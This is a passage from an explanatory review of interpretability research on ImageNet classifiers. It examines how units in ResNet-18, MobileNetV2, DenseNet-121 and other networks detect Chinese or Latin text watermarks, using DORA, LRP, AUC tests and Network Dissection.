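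Clustering the heatmaps produces groups of images and shows which pixels in each image mattered to one class, but it doesn't identify a unit. The relevance on the characters could have passed mainly through one channel of VGG-16 that responds to writing, or through dozens of channels for strokes, corners and dark bands that each add a little to the "carton" score. The pixel heatmap might look much the same in both cases.

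LRP's intermediate results contain the information needed to tell these apart. LRP computes a relevance for every unit between the output and the pixels, including those in the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer. One can add up each channel's relevance over all the watermarked cartons, do the same for unmarked ones, and see which channels differ. Delzer and Bender also describe conditional relevance propagation, a later extension of LRP that propagates relevance back through selected channels only. This gives a separate heatmap for each channel, and a channel whose heatmap covers the characters in many pictures is a good candidate for a detector unit.

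A channel with high relevance on watermarked cartons would only be a candidate watermark detector, because it might respond to any busy pattern in the middle of the frame. Heatmaps for "carton" could also miss a channel that responds reliably to text, because the channel would get almost no relevance if VGG-16 used it only to recognize menus.

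## Chinese and Latin text detectors in ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121

A heatmap traces a class output back to the pixels but doesn't identify which units respond to the watermark. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) compared all the units in a layer with one another, without choosing a class or using any photographs, and picked out the ones least like the rest. In three widely used ImageNet networks, some of these units detect Chinese or Latin characters. The paper lists the units' numbers, so anyone who downloads the same copy of ResNet-18 can inspect one of them, unit 154.

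ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones, and each layer in DenseNet-121 receives feature maps from many earlier layers, not just the previous one. Like ResNet-50, all three compute their class outputs from the averages of the last layer's channels, so a text detector in that layer can affect a class output directly.

### Comparing units by their synthetic images

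DORA (data-agnostic representation analysis) begins by making several synthetic preferred images for every unit in the layer. For ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues made five per unit, or 2,560 images for the 512 units, using 500 optimisation steps for each image.

They then ran these images back through the network and recorded how strongly every unit in the layer responded, not just the unit that each image was made for. In a layer of $K$ units, this gives unit $i$ a response vector

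$$r_i = (a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots, a_{iK})$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on the synthetic images of unit $i$. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their vectors:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\sqrt{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

This distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has three units. The images for unit 1 produce activations of 10, 8 and 1 in units 1, 2 and 3, those for unit 2 produce 7, 9 and 2, and those for unit 3 produce 1, 0 and 12. Units 1 and 2 respond strongly to each other's images, and the distance between them is 0.13. Units 1 and 3 respond only weakly to each other's images, and their distance is 0.65. The distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, so doubling every value in a unit's vector would not change it.

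The distance between units with similar triggers should be small. For example, a unit for terrier faces will probably respond to the synthetic images of a unit for spaniel ears, since both contain fur. Bykov and colleagues tested this on class outputs, whose labels have known meanings. They compared the distances between outputs with the distances between their labels in WordNet, across eight ImageNet networks and eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. They concluded that the distance agrees with human judgement of similarity.

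The last step is to look for outliers with the local outlier factor, which gives a high score to a unit that is much farther from its nearest neighbours than those neighbours are from their own. A person then looks at the synthetic images of the highest-scoring units.

The researcher decides in advance what share of the units to flag as outliers. A setting of 1% flags about 13 of MobileNetV2's 1,280 channels whether or not anything in the network is unusual, so the number of outliers isn't a finding in itself.

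Whether this search finds a group of similar text detectors depends on the size of the group and on how many neighbours the method considers. With 20 neighbours, a common default, a unit in a tight group of seven has six neighbours inside the group and 14 outside it. If those 14 are far away, the unit can still count as an outlier despite its six close neighbours.

The search needs no photographs, which helps when the training data are unavailable. Bykov and colleagues give the example of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions without releasing the data. One CLIP unit detects things related to Star Wars. Its synthetic images make this clear, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most don't, because ImageNet has little Star Wars content.

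### Random characters on 998 photographs

Shapes resembling Chinese text in a synthetic image are only weak evidence that a unit detects such text, so Bykov and colleagues also tested the units on photographs. They started with a public set of one photograph per ImageNet class and removed two, of a carton and a terrapin, because they already had Chinese watermarks, leaving 998.

They then made a copy of each 224 by 224 pixel photograph with seven Chinese characters in font size 30 at a random position. For each copy, they drew the characters at random from the 20 most common ones. They made a second set in much the same way with letters of the English alphabet. Both halves of each set contain the same photographs, so a unit unaffected by the text would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

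A network trained on carton photographs could have learned the name of a particular factory, or the Chinese word for "cardboard box", without learning to detect writing in general. The random strings rule this out as an explanation of a high score. Seven draws from 20 characters allow 1.28 billion strings if characters can repeat, so a particular name would almost never appear. The random positions also rule out the possibility that a high-scoring unit responds only to marks in one corner.

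A unit that detected only a single common character would have an AUC of at most about 0.67. Any one of the 20 characters appears in about a third of the strings, so images with that character would be ranked correctly in every comparison and the rest in about half. By the same reasoning, a unit with an AUC of 0.94 must respond to at least 88% of the strings.

The test can't show that the unit responds to writing rather than to thin strokes in general. Adding scribbles of the same size would help distinguish these, as would testing each unit on the other script. Bykov and colleagues report each named unit's AUC only on the script it appears to detect, so it is unclear how strongly the Chinese detectors respond to Latin letters.

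The added text is also fairly large. If each Chinese character is about 30 pixels wide, the seven together span about 210 pixels, nearly the width of the image. Each position on a 7 by 7 map corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, so the string fills roughly one row of the map. The string resembles the line of characters across many carton photographs. A small mark like "alibaba" in the corner would raise the average much less, so a high AUC on this test doesn't imply that the unit would detect it.

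### The numbered units

In ResNet-18, the strongest outlier was unit 154. Its synthetic images contain patterns that resemble Chinese characters, although ImageNet has no class for Chinese writing. Its AUC on the Chinese test set was 0.94, higher than that of any other unit in the layer, and its nearest neighbours came next. (Bykov and colleagues say that they found five outliers in this network but list six. One percent of 512 is 5.12, so rounding may be the reason.)

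Bykov and colleagues looked at the neighbours of unit 154 and found six more units of this kind (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489), whose synthetic images show similar patterns. They also ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and displayed the 15 that activated each of the seven units most. Some of these photographs had Chinese watermarks. Unit 154's synthetic images and top photographs both indicate that it responds to added text, so it is a well-supported detector unit.

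The choice of outlier method doesn't seem to matter much for this unit. The first version of the study, from June 2022, applied ten methods to the same layer rather than the local outlier factor alone. Eight of the ten flagged unit 154, whether they were set to flag 5% of the units or 1%.

The same procedure flagged 13 of the 1,280 channels in MobileNetV2. The synthetic images for four of them, channels 397, 484, 806 and 1131, contained Chinese patterns. These four channels and their neighbours form a distinct cluster on a map of the layer and are sensitive to the added characters.

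DenseNet-121 has 1,024 channels in its last layer. To save time, Bykov and colleagues used only 150 optimisation steps per image. With a 1% threshold, the method flagged ten channels, including channel 768, which detects Chinese characters. The five closest neighbours of channel 768 have similar synthetic images.

A Latin text detector, channel 427, appeared only when they loosened the threshold to 3.5%, which flagged 35 channels. Its AUC on the Latin test set was 0.84. Three of its neighbours, channels 463, 507 and 733, also respond to added Latin text. (Channels 427 and 768 both kept detecting text after further training on chest X-rays.)

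| Network and threshold | Units in the layer | Flagged | Text detectors named among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 5 or 6 | 154 (Chinese) |
| MobileNetV2, 1% | 1,280 | 13 | 397, 484, 806, 1131 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet-121, 1% | 1,024 | 10 | 768 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet-121, 3.5% | 1,024 | 35 | 768 (Chinese), 427 (Latin) |

The test is harder for a Latin detector than for a Chinese one, so the AUCs of 0.84 for channel 427 and 0.94 for unit 154 don't show that channel 427 is a worse detector. Latin letters are narrower than Chinese characters, so seven of them cover less of the map and raise its average less. Some of the clean photographs also contain Latin writing, such as those from the classes "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". A perfect Latin detector would rank some of these above a photograph with seven added letters, which would lower its AUC.

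Which channel is identified as the Latin text detector also depends on the settings. The first version of the study identified channel 885, with an AUC of 0.77. With the revised method, channel 427, which separates the images better, appeared only among the top 35. Neither search gives a complete list of the text detectors in DenseNet-121, and ranking all 1,024 channels by AUC would be a more direct way to get one.

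### Carton, swab, apron, monitor and broom

To see which classes the ResNet-18 detectors might affect, Bykov and colleagues looked at how the network classified images synthesized to activate the detectors. It frequently predicted "carton", "apron", "swab" (a mop), "monitor" or "broom", often with high scores. They then synthesized images to activate selected class outputs, and these contained similar Chinese patterns.

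The synthetic images activate the text detectors very strongly, so the top-ranked classes are probably those with the largest weights to these detectors. One could also read these weights directly, although other units also respond to the synthetic images and contribute to the result.

"Carton" is unsurprising because many of its training photographs have Chinese watermarks. The other four classes are household or office goods that sellers photograph for online shops, so their training photographs may have similar marks, but this is a guess. Bykov and colleagues infer that the network tends to assign watermarked images to one of these classes.

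That inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than photographs do. A detector could therefore determine the network's prediction on a synthetic image generated to activate it, but raise the apron score of a watermarked goldfish photograph too little to change the predicted label.

Bykov and colleagues also found that the class outputs for "broom" and "safe" (the metal box) share watermarked images among the ordinary photographs that activate them most. Brooms and safes look different and serve different purposes, so the watermark is a good candidate for what connects the two outputs. The photographs could also share something else, such as the plain white background of a product picture. Removing the watermark from the shared images, or adding it to other photographs, would show how much of the connection comes from the text.

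This comparison could be useful for many classes besides brooms and safes. WordNet gives an expected distance for each pair of classes. If two class outputs are much closer in the network than their meanings suggest, one can look for the reason in their shared top images. Sometimes the reason will be harmless, as with a ping-pong ball and an egg, which look alike.

### Are unwanted units rare and unlike the rest?

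DORA can find a text detector only if it stands out from the other units. Most ImageNet classes are animals or everyday objects, and a text detector has less in common with a fur detector than two fur detectors have with each other, so it seems plausible that text detectors would be outliers. However, units can also be outliers for harmless reasons.

Text detectors were a minority of the flagged units. In MobileNetV2, Bykov and colleagues identified Chinese patterns in four of the 13 flagged channels. In DenseNet-121, they named one text detector among the first ten and two among the first 35. In CLIP, the method flagged six of 2,048 channels. The one with the highest outlier score responds to white images and white backgrounds. They could not conclude that the other five were undesirable, since these seemed to detect rare but natural things.

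The search still does better than picking units at random, at least in MobileNetV2. Even if one channel in ten detected Chinese text, 13 random picks would include four or more such channels only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker for ResNet-18: if the seven units in the cluster are its only Chinese detectors, six random picks would include at least one of them about 8% of the time.

In the first version of the study, Bykov and colleagues tested the search on a network where they knew which units it should find. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of ten kinds of animal, with three yellow stripes added to 15% of the cat pictures. During training, they forced ten of the 512 units in the feature layer to respond to the stripes. The ten outlier methods separated these units from the rest with AUCs ranging from 0.51, which is practically chance, to 0.97. The local outlier factor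 scored 0.93.

This shows that the search can work when its assumption holds. Here, the training procedure made it hold by penalising all the other units for responding to the stripes, which kept the response within a small group. In an ordinary network, trained without this penalty, the response to a useful cue could spread over many units.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. If a large share of the units responds to text, the method treats those units as normal because they are each other's neighbours, and it might even flag the units that don't respond to text. This could realistically happen. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found many class outputs that are sensitive to Chinese characters, and their count across twenty networks also covers feature layers.

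The results for ResNet-18 suggest a core of strong Chinese-character detectors surrounded by units with a weaker response. When Bykov and colleagues coloured the map of the layer by sensitivity to Chinese characters, units nearer the cluster around unit 154 were better at detecting them. DORA is suited to finding such a core, and one can then explore outwards from it, as they did with the neighbours of unit 154. A network in which a hundred units each responded weakly to text might have no such core.

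Some units are also difficult to interpret because they have more than one trigger. Bykov and colleagues saw such units only in CLIP, where the same unit can respond to a picture of a pizza and to the written word "pizza". They report that units in ImageNet-trained networks generally have one trigger, though the GoogLeNet channel for animal faces and car bodies is an exception. Making several synthetic images per unit helps, but they might all show the same trigger.

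### How much a synthetic image can prove

This search computes the distances between units from synthetic images, and a person looks at the same images to recognise the characters. Several researchers have questioned whether such images are good evidence of how a network handles photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's synthetic preferred image can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a few units to a copy of GoogLeNet, including a small classifier that recognises whether the input is a photograph or an image produced by optimisation. One of the new units responded to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic preferred image showed a donut. They could use the same method to rearrange the synthetic images of the whole output layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to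 68.7%.

Nobody has reason to think that someone tampered with the standard copies of ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121, so the demonstration matters more for an auditor examining a network supplied by someone else. But the trick works because photographs and synthetic images are easy to tell apart (the small classifier was right 99.5% of the time), and that is also true for ordinary networks.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared the activations from photographs with those from the class's synthetic image in every layer. If the network processes the synthetic image for "cat" like a photograph of a cat, the two should activate roughly the same units. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations from the synthetic image and photographs of the same class were hardly more similar than activations from photographs of two different classes.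 The similarity increased in the last third.

The text detectors in the three networks are all in the last layer before the class outputs, where this objection is weaker. Bykov and colleagues computed the distances between units from synthetic images and again from the most activating photographs, and the two sets of distances correlated strongly in the last layers of the network. Replacing photographs with synthetic images therefore probably has little effect on which units count as neighbours there. However, Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network computed them in the same way.

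A more basic objection is that a synthetic preferred image shows only what activates a unit most. Two units could have the same preferred image, full of Chinese characters, while one responds to even the faintest watermark and the other only to text that fills the frame. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, is not enough to reliably predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This holds for neural networks in general, and still holds for networks trained in the usual way.

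The proof is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that synthetic images usually mislead people. In the experiments of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw synthetic images for a channel and then chose which of two photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 65% of the time when they saw only one synthetic image. Participants who saw highly activating photographs instead were more accurate, faster and more confident. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that simpler methods can give people the same intuitions, and adds that many synthetic images are impossible to interpret.

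*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual defence of optimisation, which is that it separates the cause of a response from things that merely occur alongside it. An experiment participant shown only photographs could predict the activations of a carton-related unit well without knowing whether the unit detects the box or the characters.

Optimisation without constraints tends to produce fine, high-contrast patterns that a viewer could mistake for writing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) suppressed these patterns with the random changes between steps that Olah and colleagues introduced. The resulting images agreed with typical photographs for six concepts, including boats, cats and pool tables, but text was not one of them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a newer method, MaCo, which fixes the overall amount of coarse and fine detail at the average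 for a set of real photographs. The optimisation can then change only how that detail lines up, so it can't fill the image with static.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such constraints may introduce biases of their own when researchers design them by hand. For a unit that responds to dense strokes, for instance, a constraint that favours natural-looking images might produce shapes that look more like real characters than is necessary to activate the unit.

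If the optimisation alone produced the Chinese patterns, the synthetic images of most units should contain them. Bykov and colleagues found them mainly in small clusters of units, which also responded to real characters on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with real photographs, and using the synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm what a unit does. The evidence for units 154, 427 and 768 meets that standard because it includes the AUC test and the photographs that most activate each unit.

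The evidence on classes is more uneven. For "carton", the heatmaps from VGG-16 and the goldfish photographs independently support the link, and for "broom", the watermarked top photographs support it. For "apron", "swab" and "monitor", Bykov and colleagues relied on synthetic images alone. A simple check would be to measure how much the characters on the 998 existing photographs raise those three class outputs.

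## A count across twenty pre-trained networks

*Mark My Words* comes close to running that check. Bykov and colleagues added text to the same 998 photographs and computed an AUC for every class output, including "apron" and "monitor", and every feature-layer unit in twenty ImageNet networks. This is the most direct evidence on how common text-sensitive units are, although some of those units may not be detectors.

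### The networks and the added text

The twenty networks are AlexNet, four VGG networks, four ResNets, two wider relatives of ResNet (ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101), three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception V3, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2, and two transformers, ViT and BEiT. The transformers cut a photograph into square patches and process the patches as a sequence instead of sliding filters across it. Eleven of the twenty networks come from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), so agreement among most of the twenty is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if the networks were unrelated.

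Each photograph has four marked copies, one with seven random Chinese characters, one with seven Latin letters, one with seven Hindi characters and one with seven digits. The copies are otherwise like those in the test of unit 154. The class outputs alone give 80,000 AUCs (1,000 outputs × 20 networks × 4 kinds of text).

The feature layers differ in size. ResNet-18's has 512 units, while AlexNet and the VGG networks have a fully connected layer of 4,096. One percent of the layer is therefore about 5 units in ResNet-18 and 41 in AlexNet, so the researchers compare feature layers by the share of sensitive units rather than the number.

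### Why a unit that falls silent also counts

To measure sensitivity, Bykov and colleagues use

$$d = \max(A,\; 1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the AUC. The measure runs from 0.5, for a unit that doesn't separate the two sets at all, to 1, for a unit that separates them perfectly in either direction.

A unit that text deactivates can influence a class just as much as one that text activates, because the weights to the class outputs can be negative. Suppose a unit's activation is about 6 on clean photographs and about 1 on watermarked ones, and its weight to "carton" is −0.5. It contributes −3 to the carton score of a clean photograph and −0.5 to that of a watermarked one, so the watermark raises the score by 2.5. A unit that goes from 1 to 6 and has a weight of +0.5 would produce the same rise. The AUC is near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second, but $d$ is near 1 in both.

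$d$ doesn't show whether text raises or lowers an output, so the researchers ranked the classes by their plain AUC, averaged over the twenty networks. A class whose output rises in ten networks and falls in the other ten would average about 0.5, so a class reaches the top only if its output moves in the same direction in most networks. The networks have different architectures and started from different random weights, but they were trained on largely the same photographs, so a consistent direction suggests that the cause lies in the photographs.

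Bykov and colleagues found classes at the bottom of the ranking whose outputs reliably fall when Chinese text appears. The other three kinds of text had no comparable effect. The researchers describe this finding as the first evidence that ImageNet classes can detect the absence of a watermark.

It's a less surprising result than it sounds, because ordinary training would tend to produce it. The push that one photograph exerts on the weight between unit $k$ and class $c$ is

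$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}} = (y_c - p_c)\,u_k$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Take a watermarked photograph of a carton that activates a text unit at 2, and suppose the network gives "carton" a probability of 0.6, "crate" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The weight to "carton" gets a push of +0.8, the weight to "crate" gets −0.6, and the remaining 998 weights share −0.2. The pushes always add up to zero, so a gain for some classes comes with a loss for others. The loss is greatest for the classes that the network most often confuses with "carton". In this example, the network would learn to treat the text as evidence against "crate".

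### Up to 285 class outputs

Nearly all of the networks have class outputs that are highly sensitive to Chinese text. GoogLeNet has the most, with 285 of its 1,000. Bykov and colleagues report that a significant proportion of units in the feature layers are also sensitive, and that several networks, including DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, have at least several of these units with a $d$ above 0.95.

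That 0.95 is the only cut-off they state in their text. They describe the 285 outputs as having a "high degree of differentiability" without attaching a number to it, and they don't write out the percentages for the feature layers. (The paper is a nine-page workshop contribution, which may explain this.)

The missing cut-off matters because the count could depend heavily on it. Suppose a unit's activations on clean and on watermarked photographs both follow a bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$, and the text moves the average by $\mu$. Then

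$$d = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of one $\sigma$ gives a $d$ of 0.76. Reaching 0.9 takes a shift of 1.8 $\sigma$, and reaching 0.95 takes 2.3.

In a hypothetical layer of 512 units whose shifts follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of 0.8 $\sigma$, about 181 units would have a $d$ above 0.7, 70 above 0.8, 12 above 0.9 and only 2 above 0.95. Depending on the threshold, someone could truthfully report that a third of this layer is sensitive to text or that almost none of it is. Real layers won't follow this curve exactly, but the count will depend on the threshold in any layer with a gradual range of responses.

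The figure for GoogLeNet also doesn't mean that 285 classes have watermarked training photographs. Each unit in the feature layer has a weight to all 1,000 class outputs, so a few strong text units could change hundreds of outputs by small amounts. If the count uses $d$, as the description suggests, it also includes outputs that fall, and some of these may fall only because their classes compete with "carton".

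In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for unit 154 of ResNet-18 and found no higher value in its layer, yet the later survey found several units above 0.95 in the same layer. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies used the same photographs, and even drawing new photographs and new characters would typically move an AUC of 0.94 by only about 0.006. Some of the units above 0.95 may be ones that text deactivates, which a ranking by AUC would put at the bottom. The two studies may also have used different copies of the network or drawn the text differently.

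### "Web site" and "broom"

Chinese text gives clearly higher average AUCs than the other three kinds. The other kinds mostly raise outputs such as "web site" and "book jacket", while Chinese text mostly raises classes with no natural link to writing. Bykov and colleagues name "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and conclude that these classes depend on a spurious correlation, as "carton" does. They don't draw this conclusion for the other kinds of text.

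Some of the difference in the averages could well come from the Chinese copies having more ink on them, since the characters are wider and usually have more strokes.

It doesn't explain why the classes differ, though. If Chinese text just had the same effect as other writing, only stronger, "web site" and "book jacket" should top the Chinese list too, with higher values. Hindi writing is probably rare in ImageNet, so the networks had little opportunity to learn anything specific about it, and the Hindi copies raise the same sort of classes as Latin letters do. The networks seem to respond to unfamiliar writing as they do to writing in general. Chinese characters evidently have some further association, and the watermarks are the best candidate for its source.

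This can only be right if photographs of brooms have Chinese watermarks more often than most other training photographs. Some evidence suggests that the watermarks extend beyond cartons. The survey's appendix shows several watermarked training photographs, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* notes that a number of ImageNet classes contain them. In ResNet-18, watermarked photographs are also among those that most activate both "broom" and "safe". But the survey doesn't report what share of the photographs in these classes carry the mark, whereas the sample of 100 cartons gave that share for "carton".

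The researchers removed two photographs with Chinese watermarks from their set, one of a carton and one of a terrapin. The terrapin was the only one with such a watermark among the 999 photographs outside "carton". If the set is a fair sample, about 0.1% of the training photographs outside "carton" have one, or some 1,300 in total. A single case is very weak evidence, compatible with anything from about 30 to 7,000. Still, 1,300 would be enough for ten classes to have the watermark on a tenth of their photographs. Looking through 100 random training photographs of brooms, aprons, monitors and safes would show fairly quickly whether the watermark is that common in those classes.

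Some of these outputs may instead rise only because the objects look like cartons, as a safe does. The formula for the weights makes this less plausible, because training on watermarked cartons lowers the weight that a lookalike class gives to the text units. If the output for "safe" rises anyway, something in the photographs of safes has probably raised that weight.

The four classes are not equally good examples. Monitors often display text, many safes have a keypad with digits, and aprons sometimes have slogans on them, but brooms have no obvious connection to writing. "Monitor" is the most doubtful example, because a network could reasonably learn that writing goes with screens. If that were the explanation, Latin letters should also raise this output strongly, since the writing on the monitors in ImageNet is probably mostly in Latin script. Comparing the two scripts class by class would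 show whether they do.

The other half of the inference, that the responses to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits are harmless, is weaker. Text is a sensible cue for recognising web sites, and using it isn't a shortcut in the training data, but it could still lead a network to misclassify a photograph of a goldfish with a shop's address across it.

The survey could also have missed Latin shortcuts. The small "alibaba" mark on carton photographs is a particular word in a particular corner, and *Disentangled Explanations* mentions that a domain name or timestamp often appears at the bottom right of these photographs. Random strings are the right choice for finding units that respond to a script, but a unit that responds only to one of these marks would hardly react to seven random letters at a random position.

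### Chance, controls and predictions

With so many units and classes, some will have a high AUC by luck, so it is worth working out how high. If a unit's activations have nothing to do with the text, the standard deviation of its AUC is

$$\sigma_A = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1997}{12 \times 998^2}} \approx 0.013$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of watermarked and clean photographs. An AUC of 0.95 is about 35 standard deviations from 0.5. Even among 80,000 AUCs, the most extreme one would typically be only about 4.4 standard deviations away, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.56.

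The formula assumes that the watermarked and clean photographs are two separate samples. The survey uses the same photographs with and without text, so a high $d$ is even less likely to arise by chance. It therefore reflects a real response to something in the added text.

That something is harder to identify, because Bykov and colleagues didn't test an overlay without writing. The other three kinds of text are a partial control, since they also add sharp edges and thin lines, but they differ from Chinese characters in width and density as well as in script. A unit that responds to any dense strokes could have a high $d$ for Chinese, a middling one for Hindi and a low one for digits without being specific to writing. Cutting the Chinese characters into pieces and rearranging them would test for this, because the overlay would have the same amount of ink but no writing. A second control, Korean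 text of the same size, would show whether the response is specific to Chinese.

The design avoids a common problem with overlays, that they hide the object, because each class has at most one photograph in the set. If the text covers the goldfish, the goldfish output may fall on that photograph, but this affects only one comparison set out of 998 and can hardly change the AUC. "Carton" has no photograph in the set, so its AUC comes entirely from pictures of other things.

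A high $d$ also doesn't imply that any prediction changes. In principle, all 285 sensitive outputs in GoogLeNet could shift without changing any predicted label.

The AUC compares one output across many photographs, but a prediction depends on how the outputs compare with each other on a single photograph. If text raised all 1,000 outputs by the same amount, every output could look sensitive even though the softmax probabilities would not change. This is unlikely in a trained network, because the training updates to the output weights sum to zero across classes, but a smaller shared increase could still add to the count.

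Li and colleagues found that networks lose accuracy on watermarked validation photographs, and Bykov and colleagues suggest that the sensitive outputs could be the reason. That is plausible, but the survey's counts can't establish it. One test would be whether the networks with the largest number of sensitive outputs also lose the most accuracy. A better test would be whether the wrong answers are mainly the classes at the top of the Chinese list.

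### Are the units rare after all?

*DORA* looks for unwanted units among a layer's outliers, which assumes that such units are uncommon. The survey seems to contradict this assumption, since it found a significant proportion of sensitive units in the feature layers.

Both findings can be true, because the two studies use different thresholds for what counts as a detector. "At least several" units above 0.95 in a layer of 512 is a small group, about the size an outlier search can find. The significant proportion includes units with weaker responses. This would fit the core of strong detectors around unit 154 in ResNet-18.

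Some evidence suggests that the strongest units hold most of the information about text, which would make the weaker ones matter less. When the researchers reused DenseNet-161 for another task, leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of its features made the new class outputs considerably less sensitive. If the response were spread evenly over a large part of the layer, removing so few units should have made little difference.

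Ranking a layer's units by $d$ gives the full list of sensitive units, which an outlier search does not. It needs only the 998 photographs and their marked copies. But one has to know beforehand which mark to add. The idea of adding Chinese characters to photographs of brooms came from the earlier work on cartons.

### Newer networks

No one appears to have repeated the count on more recent networks. Before the survey appeared, Li and colleagues found that CLIP uses the watermark as a sign of "carton", but they measured its predictions and didn't look for the units responsible.

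*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, includes a watermark test on CLIP, SigLIP (a similar network from Google) and DINOv2 (which Meta trained without labels). The test measures how much a watermark lowers accuracy on each of ten ImageNet classes. It can't show how common this sensitivity is, because the evaluation keeps only the class and watermark pairs where accuracy drops significantly. The training images for the task also carry a watermark that belongs to their class, which is meant to make the models more sensitive.

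The watermarks in *SwordBench* are also words, such as "church" in transparent letters across the picture. CLIP learned from captions and can respond to the meaning of a written word, so "church" could mislead it for reasons unrelated to watermarks in its training data. A unit count for CLIP would have to separate these two effects. Watermarks made of random characters would separate them reasonably well, because they have a recognisable script but spell nothing.

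## Units labelled by people, by captions and by text search

The survey of twenty networks covered only the kinds of text that Bykov and colleagues chose to add. Labelling units without looking for any particular cue could show how common text units are compared with units for grass or water, and could reveal marks that nobody suspected. Several groups have labelled ImageNet units this way, some of them thousands of units, but they were mostly interested in other questions and rarely give a separate total for text units.

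### A fixed list of concepts

*Network Dissection* compares where in an image a unit responds with where people have marked a known concept. The concepts come from Broden, which merges five sets of labelled photographs and has 1,197 labels in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

For each unit, the procedure finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The positions above that level form the unit's mask, $M_k$. The match with concept $c$ is the overlap between this mask and the labelled pixels $L_c$, divided by the area that the two cover together:

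$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

If the mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 2,000 and they share 300, the score is 300/2,700, or 0.11. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

None of the six categories is for text. A unit that detects lettering could still match an object that usually has writing on it, such as a signboard, and would appear in the results as a sign detector. Otherwise it would get no label, or the label of something that looks similar. In one scene-recognition network, people described a unit as a window detector, but the procedure matched it to the texture "chequered". The researchers warn that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden, so a lack of text labels would be weak evidence that a network has no text units.

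Adding "watermark" to the list of concepts might not help much. The unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels by construction, so a concept that covers 0.02% of them can score at most 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If a typical watermark covers 2% of a photograph, at least one photograph in a hundred would need a watermark for even a perfect detector to pass. Watermarks are probably rarer than that in most collections.

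*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied the same list to more networks, including DenseNet-161. ResNet-152 had units for the largest number of distinct concepts and AlexNet for the smallest. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some of the many unlabelled units could respond to text.

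One of the experiments supports studying single units. The researchers replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which preserve all the information in the layer. In a network trained on scenes, the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller drop in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Single units are therefore better places to look for concepts than random mixtures, although a carefully chosen mixture could still represent text better than any one unit.

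A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this by switching units off in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting them to zero lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered this accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The same test on "carton" in an ImageNet network could show whether text units matter for that class.

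### Five units for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, avoided the fixed list by asking people whether each unit responds to the object or to something else. They ranked the units in the feature layer by their average contribution to a class:

$$I_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\bar u_k^{(c)}$$

Here $\bar u_k^{(c)}$ is the average activation of unit $k$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $w_{ck}$ is the unit's weight to that class. They kept the top five units per class for 232 classes, which they chose mainly for unusually high or low accuracy.

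Five paid workers judged each pairing of a unit with a class. They saw the five images of the class that activated the unit most, heatmaps showing where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. They decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the unit spurious for that class.

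This happened for 160 of the 1,160 pairings, or 14%, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. There are fewer distinct units, because the same unit can count for several classes. Unit 925, for example, is on the list for drakes, coots, black swans and hippopotamuses, presumably because it responds to water.

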